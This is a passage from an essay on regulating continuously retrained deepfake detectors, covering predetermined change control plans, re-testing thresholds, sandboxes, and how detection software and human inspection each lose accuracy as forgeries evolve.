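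In 2022, Congress wrote a compromise into American medical device law called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer of an AI device tells the FDA in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they involve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan still needs one if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The AI Act has a similar but narrower rule. A system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its provider determined and documented beforehand.

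A plan for a deepfake detector could allow retraining every three months on videos from new generators. Before each release, an independent laboratory would test the new version on real videos and secret fakes, with old and new examples of each. If the version missed more than 2% of the fakes from any generator or flagged more than 1% of the real videos, the firm would have to keep the old version and tell the regulator within a week. Both the detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of older real videos and the one that got worse on LTX 2.3 would have failed this test.

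The regulator does more work at the start, because it has to judge the procedure for making future versions as well as the current version. It also gives up reviewing each update before customers rely on it. A plan covers only the changes that somebody foresaw. If a new kind of fake requires a completely different detector, the firm has to apply again, probably at a bad moment, so the regulator needs a fast route for emergency applications.

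Without such an arrangement, approval conflicts with improvement. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a detector that its developers keep retraining, partly by rewarding outsiders for supplying new forgeries. To compare it with other products, the developers had to freeze one version. A regulator that approved only the frozen version would require banks to use software that its makers had already replaced. If the regulator approved whichever version was current, the trial results would describe software no longer in use.

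### Approved methods age too

Supporters of sandboxes can reply that permanently approved methods also get worse, usually without anyone measuring it. The Regulatory Review reports that they argue gradual, evidence-based rulemaking may suit fast-moving technology better than traditional regulation. If an ordinary approval takes three years and a sandbox takes nine months, the public gets the better method more than two years earlier.

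Human visual inspection is a good example of an approved method that has become less reliable as threats have changed. In the *DF26* study, people recognised 53% of the new fakes, compared with 75% of those in the older-style collection, while they did equally well on real videos from both. They recognised 25% of one group of LTX 2.3 videos, though several detectors did reasonably well on it. The participants were mostly students watching silent five-second clips, and a trained bank employee who can talk to the customer should do better. But a law that requires a person to inspect the video contains no procedure for detecting when people can no longer tell real videos from fakes.

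The argument supports comparing the new method with the old one on today's attacks, not only with a fixed limit. Suppose the new software now misses 3% of forgers, above its limit of 2%, while the employee misses 12%. Withdrawing the software would quadruple the number of forgers who get through. The sensible response is to keep it, add other protection, and look for something better than either.

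But the argument fails if the new method loses accuracy faster than the old one. If the employee misses 1% of forgeries when the trial starts and that rate doubles every 24 months, while the software misses 0.5% and its rate doubles every six months, the two rates are equal after eight months. A regulator that decides in month nine would approve software that missed half as many forgeries as the employee when the trial started but now misses slightly more.

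Software could well become outdated faster than employees' training, because every copy has the same weakness, and anyone who discovers it can exploit it at every bank. This partly supports another objection in The Regulatory Review, that sandboxes can make a product look officially sound without addressing risks to the whole system. But a firm can update its software at 40 banks overnight, while retraining their employees would take months. Which method becomes outdated faster may therefore depend on whether the approval allows quick updates. Approving two or three different products also helps, so that a single weakness doesn't expose every bank.

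A regulator can compare the two methods over time by including the old one in every re-test. The attacks already exist, so this mostly takes extra employee time. If the approved method does badly, the regulator has evidence for replacing it, which it wouldn't get by testing only new methods.
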